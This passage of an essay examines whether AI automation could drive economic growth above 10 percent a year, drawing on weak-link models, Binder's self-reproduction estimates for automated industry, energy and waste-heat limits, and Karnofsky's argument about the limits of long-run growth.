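They first used American data to estimate how quickly machines and people have improved at particular tasks. Since 1950, machines across private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. But if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened, even if existing machines had kept improving.

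These estimates rest on weak data, because there are no official figures for the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti instead used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT's output implies, the lower bound of 3.6 points falls to 0.1.

Two versions of the model then project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. These figures come from a March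 2026 draft. In Jones's May talk, growth in the faster version reached 13 percent.

So the best-known model of weak links does not rule out growth of 10 percent within Moll and Imas's 15 years, although only the extreme version gets there. That version also starts from a growth rate about twice the actual American rate of 2 percent. Even the slow version leads to very fast growth in the end. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is

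Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Here Φ measures how strongly new ideas and automation feed back on each other. Jones and Tonetti estimate it at 0.95, which gives growth of 19 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent. At 0.8 the formula gives only 4 percent, so the long-run growth rate is very uncertain. But if 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5 percent a year. In the slow version, the three possible futures look alike for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell them apart using growth statistics from that period.

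In the published version of the essay, Jones writes that growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its writer expects automation much earlier than Jones does. The weak-links model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, on the reasoning that a tractor and an ox both till the soil. But new technology sometimes makes a task unnecessary, as digital cameras did with developing film. An inventive AI could remove some weak links in this way without learning to do the work.

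Research has its own bottlenecks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, because those tasks take up a growing share of research costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that checking the work could be the last task left to people, since machines might do 99 percent of a project and still have to wait for a person to approve it. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that growth can explode in Davidson and colleagues' model despite such bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

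Moll and Imas overstate their case when they treat explosive technological progress as a requirement for growth of 10 percent a year. A fully automated economy that invested 30 percent of its output could grow that fast with no new technology, if the machines were cheap enough. Automated research is essential mainly to forecasts of 30 percent or more, and to fast growth if production is never fully automated.

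### How complete automation will be, and how fast

People who agree on most of the economics can still reach very different conclusions. In spring 2023 the economist Matt Clancy debated Besiroglu on what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work people do. In *The Great Inflection?*, they defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance once such AI existed. Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent, with most of that probability on growth near the bottom of the explosive range.

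Clancy explained his doubts with a simple model of research. In it, inventing something takes many tasks, none of which can be skipped. Every task needs 1 percent more work each year, because ideas get harder to find. Machines also take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining ones. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2 percent a year through a century of continuous automation, much as it did in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive only if machines take over tasks much faster than 1 percent a year or take over all of them.

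Besiroglu accepted that logic but thought both were likely. He also argued that automation could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold even if it were far from complete. If a quarter of tasks still needed people, everyone could work on those, while the number of digital workers grew as fast as factories could make chips. Clancy would therefore have to show that a large share of tasks would resist automation and that the rest would take about a century to automate.

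In the weak-link formula, growth depends heavily on how fast machines take over tasks. The table assumes that machines take over three quarters of the tasks people do now and can do them in unlimited quantity, and that the people they replace move to the remaining quarter. Output then rises about 7-fold if σ is 0.3 and 16-fold if σ is 0.5.

| Time machines take to do so | Average growth per year, σ = 0.3 | Average growth per year, σ = 0.5 |
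|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 22% | 32% |
| 20 years | 10% | 15% |
| 30 years | 7% | 10% |
| 50 years | 4% | 6% |
| 100 years | 2% | 3% |

On these generous assumptions, growth averages more than 10 percent a year if the change takes less than about 21 years with the lower σ, or 29 with the higher one. Over a century, the same change would produce ordinary growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a more detailed simulation in which growth can exceed 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. The simulation's developers were surprised by how easily it produced such rates.

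Clancy's best evidence was historical. Companies have always had good reason to automate whatever was most expensive, and more so as wages rose. They spent more and more on research, and machines took over work such as unloading ships and assembling cars, but growth did not speed up. This history is a reason to doubt that growth would speed up if machines took over thinking.

Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each did one narrow job, and that businesses had to reorganise their factories around them at great expense. A general AI system could take over many jobs at once with fewer changes to how a business runs. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine, whereas more computing power can make one AI system better at thousands of tasks. He expected computing power to grow from enough to automate the first 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent within a few decades.

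AI's rapid progress since 2023 supports Besiroglu's view of what AI systems can do. It is much weaker evidence of how soon hospitals, building sites and government offices will hand over their work to AI, and most of the disagreement is now about this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

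## How fast machines and factories could copy themselves

Pond plants show that fast copying is physically possible, but industrial statistics are a better guide to how fast steelworks and power stations could do it. These statistics cover what each industry buys, what equipment it owns and how quickly the equipment wears out. Economists can use them to calculate the self-reproduction rate, which is how fast an economy's machines and factories would multiply if all their output went into making more of them. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method. The rate has little practical meaning today because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. If machines did all the work, the rate would be the upper limit on how fast physical production could grow with existing methods.

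### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine shop makes two new machines a year and uses 5 tonnes of steel for each. One machine in ten wears out every year.

If this economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with 50 in each industry. The steelworks make 500 tonnes, exactly enough for the machine shops to build 100 new machines. Ten old ones wear out, so the stock rises by 90, and the self-reproduction rate is 0.9 a year.

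With only 10 machines in the steelworks, there would be enough steel for 20 new machines, and the stock would grow by 10 percent. So an economy can own plenty of equipment and still start slowly because too little of it makes the right things. Moving machines between industries can also limit the damage from a problem in one of them. If poorer ore halved the steel each machine could make, the economy could put two thirds of its machines in steel, and the growth rate would fall by less than half, to 57 percent.

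With many industries, the calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry makes in a year. For each unit of output, A gives the materials used up, D the equipment worn out, and B the equipment needed. The self-reproduction rate is the highest growth rate g at which all industries can expand together.

These rates assume that new machines immediately start building more machines, so a rate of 0.9 multiplies the stock by e^0.9, or about 2.5, over a year.

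### The calculation for American industry

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder applied this method to American tables for 2017. He used the 398 sectors that the tables list both as industries and as products, and added public infrastructure such as roads. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work, but that every industry keeps its 2017 production methods.

Machine workers cost money to make, so Binder added two new industries that make them. He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000. At $30 an hour, a robot working nearly around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The $30,000 figure is a guess at the price under mass production. Humanoid robots now cost a few hundred thousand dollars because companies make them in small numbers, although Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500.

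For computing, he used the same central estimate as Erdil and Besiroglu, that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers, because it never stops and a person works only about 2,000 hours a year. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

The table gives the annual self-reproduction rate at four levels of factory use. "Emergency" means every plant runs around the clock, as in a war, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

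| Factory use | Free labour | Central costs | Ten times central costs | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 10½ months |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 7 months |

The central result is a rate of 0.79 a year. Binder published slightly higher rates before he revised the assumptions about robots and computing in May 2026.

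The rate is far above today's growth because people now consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In the fast-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent and construction from 5 to 20 percent, while robots and data centres together would make up only about 2 percent.

Binder says in a later article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly, but in his own figures the rate falls by about 40 percent, from 0.79 to 0.46. That is still far above 10 percent a year, though costs a hundred times as high would reduce growth to about 9 percent if the pattern continued. A hundredfold error in the cost estimate is unlikely for robots but easier to imagine for computing, because plausible estimates of how much computation a brain does differ by a factor of 10,000.

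### What would slow the copying

Binder then added other obstacles one at a time. The table shows their combined effect at emergency levels of factory use.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing at central costs | 0.79 | 10½ months |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
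| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Miners use the best deposits first, so a larger economy has to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimated that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first few doublings. This lowers the self-reproduction rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Even if all mining and drilling needed twenty times as much equipment, the rate would be 0.17, or about 18 percent a year.

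In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar also guess that resources would not hold growth back, because they have never capped GDP growth before. A reader fairly objected that Malthusian limits held growth back for most of history. Binder's estimate is more convincing than this historical argument because it is based on the grades of known deposits.

**Energy.** Fossil fuels are a bigger problem than metals. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. There is far more coal, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The self-reproduction rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 if the economy ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 if it ran on nuclear power. Binder agreed with another reader that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, so the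 solar figure is probably too high for today's technology.

The table above allows for only part of this cost. Starting from 0.45 instead and making similar deductions for delays and consumption gives growth of roughly 20 percent a year, which is above 10 percent but below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

**Delays.** A half-built factory produces nothing, which is expensive when the rest of the economy doubles every year. If r is the rate without delays, a simple one-industry economy grows at

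g = r × e^(−g × delay)

When r is 0.8, a one-year construction delay cuts growth to 0.49. Doubling r to 1.6 with the same delay raises growth only to 0.75, so better machines help less when construction is slow.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders install some materials just before they finish. In Binder's full model, an average delay of two years for buildings (four years of construction) lowers the rate to a little under 0.5.

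**Consumption.** How much people would consume is harder to predict. Binder used a standard rule from economics:

growth = (self-reproduction rate − ρ) / η

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Binder's results match a ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5, so people consume a little under half of net output. He thinks this may be too much, because countries and companies that reinvested more would soon outgrow the others. But with a self-reproduction rate of 0.59, reinvesting about a sixth of net output would be enough for growth of 10 percent a year.

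### Getting there from today's economy

Like the steel and machine economy with too few machines in the steelworks, the American economy has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. It has plenty of shops, offices and houses but makes few machine tools. Binder therefore modelled the change to a fast-growing mix, using a simpler table with 71 sectors. He treated electricity generation as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to multiply.

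Electricity output in this model doubles after about four years and again after about two more. A more pessimistic version assumes that people reinvest only 30 percent of output and that new plants take a year to start producing. The first doubling then takes almost seven years, so even during this slow start, physical output grows by an average of slightly more than 10 percent a year.

The size of the initial investment has surprisingly little effect on how soon output doubles. In a simplified version, if investors put 13 percent of GDP into a separate automated sector, about the share that now goes into buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent, it still doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector reinvests everything it makes.

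The main model implies tens of millions of robots within a few years. Epoch AI studied the supply of parts and reached a similar figure. It estimated that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

All these times are measured from the day machines can do every job, and the model assumes that all jobs are automated at once. Gradual automation would make the start slower. It could also leave industry with less to do after the last jobs were automated, because the shift towards machinery would already have begun.

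### Better production methods

The results so far assume the methods of 2017, which suit human workers. When Binder allowed other methods that used only technology that already existed, the self-reproduction rate rose to between 1 and 2 a year, or one doubling every four to eight months.

The most certain gain comes from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices, canteens and payroll departments. Using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could add to this gain. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because for almost all of its working life it will be a tiny part of the economy. Running every plant as well as the best ones would also help, but much of the measured gap between plants reflects differences in pricing or location rather than how well they are run.

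Going back to old methods could also raise the self-reproduction rate. The American rate, calculated from tables for earlier years, has more than halved since 1947. For seventy years, companies have replaced workers with equipment, which raises output per worker but also increases the equipment needed for each unit of output. If robots made labour cheap again, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple machinery could be a better investment than one with five workers and far more machinery. Binder let each industry choose methods from five different years and found that this could raise the rate substantially, although most products are hard to compare over such a long period.

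New technology does not always speed up copying. The technical progress that made Americans richer also made their factories slower to reproduce. To make factories copy themselves faster, engineers would have to design for it, which no company has had much reason to do.

### Energy as a speed limit

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster the copying could become with decades of engineering. It concentrates on energy because an energy system has to generate the energy needed to build its successor. If it takes T years to do this, then

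growth rate ≤ 1 / T

In Binder's model, today's large solar plants have an energy payback time T of about 1.6 years. An economy that relied on them could not grow faster than 0.64 a year, even if nothing else used energy.

Thermodynamics limits how far engineers can reduce the energy needed to make each kilogram of material. Separating iron from oxygen, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the method. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum, and they have hardly improved in decades. Most of the energy saving therefore has to come from using less material.

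Today's solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed a one-year panel made of thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots would roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. In about ten days, a system of these panels, iron-based batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line could generate as much energy as it took to build. If building it took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would take about three days.

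Building the factories that make the panels and cables takes energy too. When growth is slow, this hardly matters, because the energy is spread over decades of production. But in an economy that doubles every few weeks, most factories are new and have made very little. With this energy and construction delays included, the power system could double in about 16 days.

The 16-day figure is a limit for energy production alone, not a forecast for the economy. It also relies on parts that nobody has proved at scale, including a battery catalyst that has run for only hundreds of hours. If energy were free but production methods stayed the same, Binder's self-reproduction rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would limit growth. Robots and chips may be even harder to speed up, since their supply chains are longer. Still, the calculation shows that physics allows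 much faster growth than today's industry could achieve.

### Estimates from payback times

Davidson and Hadshar also estimated that an automated economy using current technology would take about a year to copy itself. Shulman reached shorter times by asking how soon particular machines would repay their cost. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared an AI chip costing about $30,000 with a skilled worker earning $100 an hour. If the chip could do that worker's job, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of running nonstop.

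Shulman pointed out that chips would cost more if factories had to expand quickly. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had sales of about $70 billion in 2022 and equipment worth about $100 billion. If one year's customers had to pay for a second set of equipment on top of the usual price, chips would cost almost two and a half times as much. The chip would still earn back its price in about a month.

Shulman applied the same reasoning to industrial robots. They cost $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software each could replace several factory workers, so they would pay for themselves in well under a year. For solar panels, he cited studies that found thin panels in sunny deserts take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. Expanding production quickly would lengthen this time, because new factories also take energy to build. But the price of panels has fallen from about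 $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he expects enough further progress to bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month.

The times for chips and robots are weaker evidence than the energy figures because they depend on today's wages, and an hour of skilled work would not stay worth $100 once billions of machines could do it. They show that investors would have a very strong reason to build the first machines, but not how fast a whole economy could copy itself. Binder's calculation is better evidence of that speed because it accounts for the steel, electricity and buildings the machines need. Shulman says someone who thought manufacturing technology had almost stopped improving could argue for a doubling time of one, two or even four years. A doubling time of four years would still mean growth of 19 percent a year.

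### Whether chip factories could keep up

Several readers of Binder's series expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most powerful chips. A table that treats semiconductors as one industry cannot show a shortage of these machines, and extra money may not shorten a long, complicated supply chain by much.

Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. It could also use older chips that are easier to make. Shulman added that TSMC and ASML expand cautiously because a new factory loses money if demand falls, and because they struggle to train enough engineers. AI could largely solve the training problem, and very high returns would reduce the fear of weak demand. Other makers of complicated products have grown by 30 to 50 percent a year for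 many years.

Whether chips are a serious obstacle depends largely on how much computing is needed to replace each worker. Under Binder's central assumption, replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take a little over 200 million chips. If factories made 10 million chips in the first year and raised production by 40 percent a year, they would make enough in about seven years. If each worker's job needed a hundred times as much computing, making enough chips would take about twenty years without improvements in chips or software.

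Chip supply could easily prevent the world economy from doubling every year. It is less likely to prevent growth of 10 percent a year, because a chip industry expanding by 30 or 40 percent a year could support that growth once machines did a large part of the work.

Some production steps, such as growing a crystal or cooling hot metal, also take a fixed amount of time, whatever the budget. Shulman looked for a step like this that would stop fast growth and did not find a good candidate. In Binder's solar design, the slowest steps are refining copper and nickel, which take about a week each. Chip plants may have slower steps, but a step would have to take years to keep growth below 10 percent.

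### An economy unlike any that exists

Input-output tables have a respectable forecasting record. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed them, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. But the economy he forecast was much like the one he had measured, whereas Binder's fast-growing economy has about sixteen times as much machinery in its output and no human workers. Prices would change, industries would run short of particular parts, and some plants would turn out to depend on skills or services that the tables do not record.

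Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries and got similar rates. This suggests that the result does not depend on conditions peculiar to the United States, but people run the factories in all of those countries, so the comparison cannot reveal problems that would appear only without human workers. Averaging can also make the estimated rate too low or too high. Coarser tables give slightly lower rates because they mix industries that need little equipment with ones that need a lot. But a sector's average can also hide one scarce product that everything else depends on, which would make the estimate too high.

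A deeper objection is that the calculation assumes full automation, which many sceptics doubt. Binder accepts that they may be right, but says this is a disagreement about technology rather than economics. He argues that a few remaining human tasks would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to those tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Like the generous version of the weak-links calculation, this assumes that people change jobs easily. Binder's case is stronger, though, because his fast-growing economy needs machines to do construction, mining and manufacturing, but not childcare or medicine.

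Even if the true self-reproduction rate were a quarter of 0.59, an economy that reinvested about two thirds of its net output could still grow by 10 percent a year. The argument is therefore more likely to fail because machines cannot do some essential part of the work than because of errors in the tables.

### What would test the estimate

Several of the assumptions are easy to check as the technology develops, including the price of a capable robot and the number of hours it can work before it needs a person's help. A $30,000 robot that stops every hour for a technician would not replace four workers. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, so the useful measure for computing is the cost of completing a whole job, including checking the work.

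Construction times are another good test. Binder's central case requires large factories to be built in about a year, and his faster cases require three to six months. If ordinary plants still took four years to build after automated building crews became common, his estimate would fall by about a quarter. Sales of machine tools and chip-printing equipment would also have to rise quickly before the rest of the economy could grow quickly.

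The most direct evidence would come from factories that run almost without people. If they need much more equipment per unit of output than ordinary factories, the calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that robots can simply take over existing jobs. A group of automated plants that made most of its own machinery would come closer to a real measurement, because engineers could record how long it took to produce enough steel, parts and machines to build a second group like it.

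## How long growth above 10 percent could last

Factories that copied themselves every year or two would push growth well past 10 percent, but they would also run out of room quickly. Growth could therefore reach 10 percent without staying there for long. A decade at 10 percent a year would make the world economy 2.6 times as large as it is now, a century nearly 14,000 times and a millennium 2.5 × 10^41 times. China averaged nearly 10 percent for three decades, but no country has come close to a century of such growth.

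### Energy and waste heat

People use about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, counting all fuels and electricity. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 2 × 10^17 watts, nearly 10,000 times as much. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would increase a thousandfold in 72 years at 10 percent growth, in 26 years at 30 percent, and in 10 years if the economy doubled every year.

If energy use grew by 10 percent a year, the Earth would overheat long before fusion fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that seawater contains enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, for more than 200 years of such growth. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's fuel warms its engine, brakes and tyres, and a computer chip turns all its electricity into heat. The planet can lose this heat only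 by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. Carbon dioxide does not cause this warming, so switching to fission or fusion power would not prevent it.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the effect:

warming = 288 × [(1 + 4Q / (0.7 × 1,360))^(1/4) − 1]

Here Q is the heat from human activity in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, 1,360 is the strength of sunlight in the same units, 0.7 is the share of sunlight the planet absorbs, and 288 is today's average temperature in kelvins. Q is now about 0.04, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7, so waste heat adds little to warming yet. The table applies the formula to higher levels of energy use and shows how soon energy use would reach each level if it grew as fast as output.

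| Energy use (today = 1) | Warming from waste heat | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1°C | 78 | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.2°C | 156 | 48 | 18 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 11°C | 234 | 72 | 26 | 10 |
| 8,600 (all sunlight reaching the Earth) | 72°C | 307 | 95 | 35 | 13 |
| 1.9 × 10^13 (the Sun's whole output) | Impossible on Earth | 1,035 | 321 | 117 | 44 |

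Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and at about 42°C the planet could start losing its water. The formula gives 6°C of warming at roughly 500 times today's energy use.

The formula probably underestimates warming. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on the heat that the United States and Western Europe might give off in 2100, it gave 0.36°C of warming, while climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The gap could matter much more at higher temperatures. Abbot and Malani (2025) report in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that climate models show a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable, if sunlight strengthens by somewhere between 10 percent and a little over 21 percent. A thousandfold rise in energy use would have about the same effect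 as 17 percent more sunlight. A thousandfold rise is therefore a reasonable guess at the ceiling for activity on Earth, though it may be too high.

Solar power would add less heat than nuclear power, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the planet anyway. But panels are dark, so they also absorb some light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add 30 percent as much heat as nuclear plants supplying the same power. A thousandfold rise in energy use would then warm the planet by 3.6°C instead of 11°C. Real panels waste much of the light they absorb, so they would reduce the warming by less.

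Shulman's estimate of the room for growth on Earth is close to these figures. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supposed that people might harvest 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would supply 500 to 1,000 times today's energy use, or about a million watts per person.

### Output without more energy

So far, though, energy use has grown more slowly than output. Between 1965 and 2020, world output grew by about 3.3 percent a year and energy use by 2.1 percent, so output per unit of energy rose by about 1.2 percent a year, as Abbot and Malani calculate. The table shows how much longer growth could last with such improvements.

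| Yearly rise in output per unit of energy | Years until energy use is 1,000 times today's, at 3% growth | At 10% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 72 | 26 |
| 1.2% (the historical rate) | 392 | 83 | 28 |
| 3% | Never | 105 | 30 |
| 5% | Never | 148 | 32 |

A modest improvement in efficiency can remove the energy limit at ordinary growth rates, but at 10 percent growth, improvement at the historical rate delays the limit by only about a decade. Growth could continue at 10 percent for a century with no more than a thousandfold rise in energy use if output per unit of energy rose by 2.7 percent a year. That is a little more than twice the historical rate, which would be difficult but conceivable. If energy use could not rise at all, output per unit of energy would have to rise by 10 percent a year, more than eight times the historical rate.

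The kind of boom Binder describes would probably do worse than the historical rate at first, because it would mostly produce machinery, materials and power stations. Later the economy might shift towards computing, which has far more room for improvement. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if chips were as efficient, Shulman's million watts per person could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person.

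Physicists and economists have long disagreed about whether value can keep growing on a fixed supply of energy. The physicist Tom Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that it cannot. Efficiency has limits. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their electricity into motion, and the best LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Once engineers reach those limits, further growth has to come from things that need little energy or material, such as counselling or fine art.

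If half of all spending goes on physical goods when their supply stops growing, and the economy keeps growing by 10 percent a year, the share spent on physical goods falls to 5 percent after 24 years and to 0.5 percent after 48. At the 2.3 percent growth Murphy used, each tenfold fall takes a century. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody can make more. Murphy thinks this is impossible, because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. In his view, people must spend some minimum share of their income on essentials, and once spending falls to that share, the rest of the economy cannot grow faster than essentials do.

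In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy recalls a dinner conversation with an economics professor about whether growth could continue on a fixed energy supply. The professor first said that energy could become arbitrarily cheap, but later accepted that its share of GDP could not fall below about 1 percent. Murphy put the share at the time at roughly 10 percent, so output could grow tenfold on a fixed energy supply before reaching that floor. At 10 percent a year, this would take about 24 years.

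The conversation settles little, since Murphy reconstructed it from memory and admits that his own side gets most of the lines. His argument is another version of the weak-links argument, and it works only if energy is hard to replace. Abbot and Malani object that GDP measures value, not a physical quantity. A pill that prevented dementia would be worth an enormous amount and take almost no energy to make. Television let one performance entertain millions of people without theatres to seat them.

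Their data on 18 resources since about 1960 partly support both sides. World output per unit of land rose by 3.9 percent a year, and output per unit of nearly all the other resources also rose. But total use of all 18 increased, and use of lithium and aluminium grew faster than output. People have clearly learned to get more value from each unit of most resources, but have not yet shown that the world economy can grow for decades without using more of them.

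Abbot and Malani also tried to project how long ordinary growth could continue before waste heat stopped it. In one model, waste heat stops growth in less than 200 years with a β of 1.1, but never stops it if ideas get harder to find slightly more slowly (β of 0.9). They conclude that the limit may be a thousand years away but that nobody can date it confidently.

### Raising the ceiling in space

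Waste heat limits what people can do on Earth, but they could also work elsewhere in the solar system, where Shulman estimates that the solar energy and the capacity to shed heat are about 2 billion times what is available on Earth. Chips would be among the easiest things to move. A data centre in orbit could design a drug and radio the result home, adding almost no heat to the planet. Sending energy back to Earth would not avoid the limit, because the energy would turn into heat here.

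An economy with room to grow by a factor of two billion would use up that room in about 31 doublings, which would take about 225 years at 10 percent growth a year, or 31 years at one doubling a year.

Energy from other stars could prolong growth of 10 percent a year only for a limited time. Suppose people used all the energy of every star within a growing sphere. For the number of stars to rise by 10 percent a year, the sphere's radius would have to grow by a little over 3 percent a year. Once the radius was about 30 light-years, the edge would have to move at the speed of light. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use growing by 10 percent a year would reach this point in less than 400 years. After that, the number of stars could still grow, but by a smaller percentage each year.

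### Why even 2 percent growth cannot last

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* applies the same kind of reasoning to growth rates that people regard as normal. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years, which is less time than has passed since people began farming. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Hanson had made a similar calculation earlier, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, using the recent pace of one doubling every 15 years. That pace would multiply the economy by 10^200 in ten thousand years.

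An obvious objection is that value does not come in fixed amounts per atom. A reader in the online discussion of *This Can't Go On* compared the calculation to dividing Jeff Bezos's fortune by his 78 organs, which gives about $3 billion per organ but does not show how rich a person can become. Karnofsky agreed that the comparison with atoms was meant to convey the size of the numbers and was not an airtight argument.

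In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky then tried to imagine what the extra value could consist of. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and there were as many of these people as there are atoms in the galaxy. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (His own figure is 9,150, because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of such growth, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable, but sees no reason to expect it just because growth has been about 2 percent for a couple of centuries.

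Another reader argued that the limit should be based on information rather than matter. The Bekenstein bound, a formula from physics for the most information that a region of space can hold, gives about 4 × 10^106 bits for the galaxy. This raises the limit by a factor of more than 10^36. But because growth is exponential, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would reach the new limit after about 12,400 years, only some 4,000 years later than the old one.

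That calculation still assumes that value rises in proportion to information, which may be wrong. Ord pointed out in 2009 that even if a region of space can be in only finitely many states, nobody knows how valuable the best of those states would be. Sandberg and Manheim argue in *Limits to Value* (2021) that value must still be finite, because the people or machines that do the valuing are physical. They put the limit on value in this broad sense far above the limit on economic growth. Their argument makes endless growth very hard to defend, but Karnofsky's figure of about ten thousand years remains only a plausible guess.

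### A burst and permanent growth

An economy would reach Karnofsky's limit after about 234 doublings. That would take 8,200 years at 2 percent growth, about 1,700 years at 10 percent, about 234 years if the economy doubled every year, and about 20 years if it doubled every month. Because the limit is on the economy's size, it rules out permanent growth at any of these rates, but it doesn't rule out 10 percent growth for a decade or two. Someone who expects 2 percent growth to continue for another 350 years already expects the economy to become a thousand times as large, and at 10 percent it would reach that size sooner.

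People often confuse how fast the economy could grow with how long growth could last. Hanson speculated that the economy might soon double every few days, and later said that familiar growth rates could not continue for ten thousand years. These views are consistent, and a very fast burst would make growth end sooner, but Econlib (2009) found it strange that he held both.

Many of Karnofsky's readers wondered why they should care about a limit thousands of years away. He answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that the long view shows how brief and unusual the present period of growth is, which should make people more open to strange futures. This is fair, but either stagnation or explosive growth would end the present period, so the argument gives no reason to think a burst of fast growth is more likely.

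For this century, the limits matter mainly for the most extreme forecasts. If the economy doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's extrapolation to a fourth era, and energy use grew as fast, energy use would rise a thousandfold in about five months. By contrast, the waste heat from thirty years of growth at 10 percent would warm the planet by only about 0.2°C, even if energy efficiency did not improve.

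## Forecasts, bets, and whether GDP would show the change

Physical limits leave room for decades of growth at 10 percent a year, but this doesn't show whether such growth is likely soon. Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth differ by a factor of more than 400. One speaker on an Epoch AI podcast joked that economists would consider a projection of 10 percent growth by 2035 insanely high, while people in AI would consider it insanely low.

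### What people in the AI industry have said

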